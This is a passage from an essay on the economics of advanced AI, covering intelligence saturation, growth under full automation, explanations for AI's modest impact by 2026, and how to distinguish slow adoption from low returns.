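Weak links may slow the benefits of AI while making it more dangerous. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that damaging one link can do great harm, for example if someone used an AI to hack the financial system. In the two-sector example with σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 34%, but a tenfold cut reduces it by 87%. A given advantage in intelligence could therefore do far more harm in an attack than good in production.

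### Intelligence and physical work

Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, make a more direct case for a plateau in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. They give the example of a baseball player with an infinitely intelligent brain, who would still miss balls that were too fast or out of reach because better thinking can only make the best use of the player's body.

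*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because someone has to be there. The paper sets σ between the two sectors at 0.6. If the amount of AI grows without limit while physical output stays fixed, total output approaches a ceiling, as in the second row of the table above. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

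In the model, workers who lose cognitive jobs move to physical ones, which raises the ceiling on output. With the baseline numbers, moving all workers to physical jobs would more than triple employment in that sector but raise its output by only about 70%, because the workers would have to share the same machinery. Wages first rise as AI makes everyone more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capacity also doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead.

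They expect physical output to remain the bottleneck because robots improve much more slowly than AI. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in the 30 years to 2025, while the price of using AI for a given task has recently been halving about every six months.

The ceiling depends on two assumptions that may not hold. Nobody has measured σ between intelligence and physical work, so Kording and Marinescu use the figure for capital and labour in American factories. If σ were 1.33 instead of 0.6, there would be no ceiling. They also hold the technology of the physical sector constant, but a brilliant engineer can design a machine that makes twice as many cars from the same steel. Saturation is a convincing account of what intelligence can do with a fixed set of tools, but it doesn't cover how much intelligence could improve the tools, which is what most people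 who expect large returns have in mind.

They also cite the Swedish finding about top earners but, as explained earlier, it does not show that returns to ability level off.

Even if total returns are limited, top-level reasoning may be worth much more on some questions than on others. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an economy with two kinds of knowledge workers. Routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty. Geniuses can create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with the distance from what people already know. When geniuses are scarce, the economy gains most if they work on questions at the boundaries of a field rather than halfway between known answers.

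If AI supplies many more geniuses, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they keep the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius. The value of another genius therefore depends on how many there already are and which questions remain.

A company might not have enough suitable questions at first. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Agrawal and Gans warn that an AI's solutions may be persuasive on paper but fail in practice because of bad data, poor management or the way people behave. Companies would have to run trials to find out which solutions work, and producing solutions faster would not speed up the trials.

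### If machines can do nearly everything

The case for very fast growth starts from most of the same premises. If growth depends on the tasks that machines can't do, it should accelerate once machines can do them, even if the machines are no better at them than people. Researchers at Epoch AI have made similar arguments for several years. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote for Epoch that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and a smaller part from research.

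Today, a company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If machines could do every task, including making more machines, they would no longer run short of workers. The growth rate would then be

(share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of machines) − (share of machines that wear out).

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that a dollar of capital supports about 40 cents of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Those numbers give growth of 3% a year. If a dollar of robots and computers produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 15%. If people also invested half of what the machines produced, it would be 45%, and the economy would double in less than two years. No machine in this example has to think better than a person, so growth like this would be evidence of high returns to copies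 but little evidence about returns to intelligence.

The hard part is reaching full automation. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may still do for decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night. Some need dexterity that robots lack, and for others people may want a human. Whether such tasks can hold back the rest of the economy depends on how essential they are. Live football matches will probably always need human players, but a shortage of footballers would not stop anyone from building houses.

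Land, minerals and energy could also become bottlenecks once labour was plentiful. Intelligence would matter more at that point, because a better reasoner might design robots that use less of these resources. A better reasoner could also bring full automation sooner by working out how to automate the last few tasks.

### Why strong AI had changed so little by 2026

In mid-2026, after an AI system had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, several writers tried to explain why ordinary life looked much the same. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, described American productivity growth as fairly strong but not amazing, and found no significant disruption to employment.

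The investor Clifford Sosin thinks superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be incremental. He invites doubters to talk to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten cleverest friends, and decide which is smarter. According to *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, which discusses Sosin's essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, he sees reasoning as a way to fill the gaps between known facts. In his view, reasoning works extremely well in law, programming and mathematics, where consistent rules connect the facts, but the gaps in biology, materials and economies are too irregular for this, and only tests can fill them.

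Sosin is right that reasoning alone produces no new observations, but a better reasoner may need far fewer observations, as the example of 1,024 genes showed. His explanation also doesn't account for why offices haven't yet made big savings. He thinks AI is close to godlike at most administrative work, a large part of what offices do, so we would expect those savings even if biology stayed slow. Either companies have not yet reorganised their offices, or other work is holding them back.

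The science writer Ruxandra Teslo blames such obstacles, including poor governance and other institutional friction. Some historical evidence supports her. Ramani and Wang cite research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that how intensively countries used new technologies explains a large part of the differences in their incomes during the 20th century. Many countries stayed poor while the technology they needed existed elsewhere. If Teslo is right, a government could get more from existing AI by changing its rules, whereas Sosin would expect many of the same limits to remain.

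Smith thinks Sosin and Chollet may be right that individual intelligence has nearly reached its limit, but gives three reasons to expect large gains anyway. One is that AI can be replicated. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a country can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting its output. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. This argument is close to Erdil and Barnett's, and also depends on how soon robots can do physical work.

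He also expects AI to capture tacit knowledge, the skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody there knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Cameras, smart gloves and other sensors could record what workers do, and AI could then suggest improvements to test.

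Ramani and Wang argue that tacit knowledge makes rapid change less likely, because AI can't learn from the internet what experts never recorded. Smith's sensors might solve that problem if workers agree to wear them and the important details are visible. But much of the gain would come only once. If half of an economy's firms were 30% less productive than the other half and caught up over ten years, output would rise by about 18% in total, or 1.6% a year. Faster improvement at the leading firms could raise growth for longer.

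Smith's third reason is "cloud laws", his term for regularities that a machine could use even though they are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists never found simple rules for how people communicate, yet language models learned to write fluently. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulence and perhaps whole economies may also follow cloud laws.

This is the most speculative of the three, and results so far are mixed. AlphaFold and learned weather models use patterns that nobody can state. In the Fragile Families contest, complex methods barely improved on a very simple model, though they had few families to learn from. If cloud laws are common, they would also be evidence for a long structured range. Smith attributes the advantage to a computer's memory and speed, but a system that finds and uses patterns beyond human reach has greater ability in the sense used here, whether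 or not Chollet would call it more intelligent.

### Slow adoption or low returns

Early measurements of AI's economic effects were small. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots saved Danish workers about 3% of their time and had no effect on employment. In a late 2024 survey of Americans by Alexander Bick and colleagues, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. Another 2025 report found that 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose AI tools, but only 5% had successfully introduced tools built for their own business.

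Kording and Marinescu read these results as signs of saturation. But the American figure of 1.4% is the share of workers who used AI, about 26%, multiplied by the 5.4% each of them saved. It could be low because AI doesn't help much, or because few people have learned to use it well. All these figures also describe much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

The table compares two imaginary economies in which the total gain starts at 1.5%. In one, AI makes a firm 30% more productive, but 5% of firms use it at first. In the other, it makes a firm 5% more productive, and 30% of firms use it at first. In both, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by half each year.

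| Year | Total gain with slow adoption and high returns | Total gain with fast adoption and low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 4.8% |

After two years, the totals differ by only 0.7 percentage points. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so the two would be hard to tell apart in national statistics. High returns may even look worse at first, because firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they produce more.

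Computers caused the same confusion. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3% a year, and fell back about a decade later. The delay suggests that slow adoption was part of the explanation. Another part, which Kording and Marinescu point out, is that computing and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, which was tiny compared with the improvement in chips.

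Surveys of adoption help only if they separate casual use from serious use. Otherwise, a firm whose staff ask a chatbot to polish emails and a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI both count as users. Researchers would learn more by following firms for several years after they adopt AI. If the gains keep growing as firms reorganise, adoption is the main limit, but if they level off quickly even in well-run firms, returns are probably low. New companies are also useful to study because they have no old procedures to replace, although they still face the same laws and slow customers.

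Profits are a poor guide to how much the public gains from AI. A firm that uses AI before its rivals can earn more for a while, but competition later forces it to pass the savings to customers. The public can therefore benefit greatly even when profits are low. High profits may also only reflect business that one company has taken from another.

The most direct test would hold adoption constant. A company that already uses AI throughout a department could give a stronger model to randomly chosen teams, leave the rest with the old one, and compare the value of each group's output over a year. If the stronger model made little difference, more intelligence would have little value in that work as currently organised. The company could then let some teams redesign their work around the stronger model. If only those teams improved, that would support Teslo's explanation, because it would suggest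 that the old way of working had limited the value of the extra ability.
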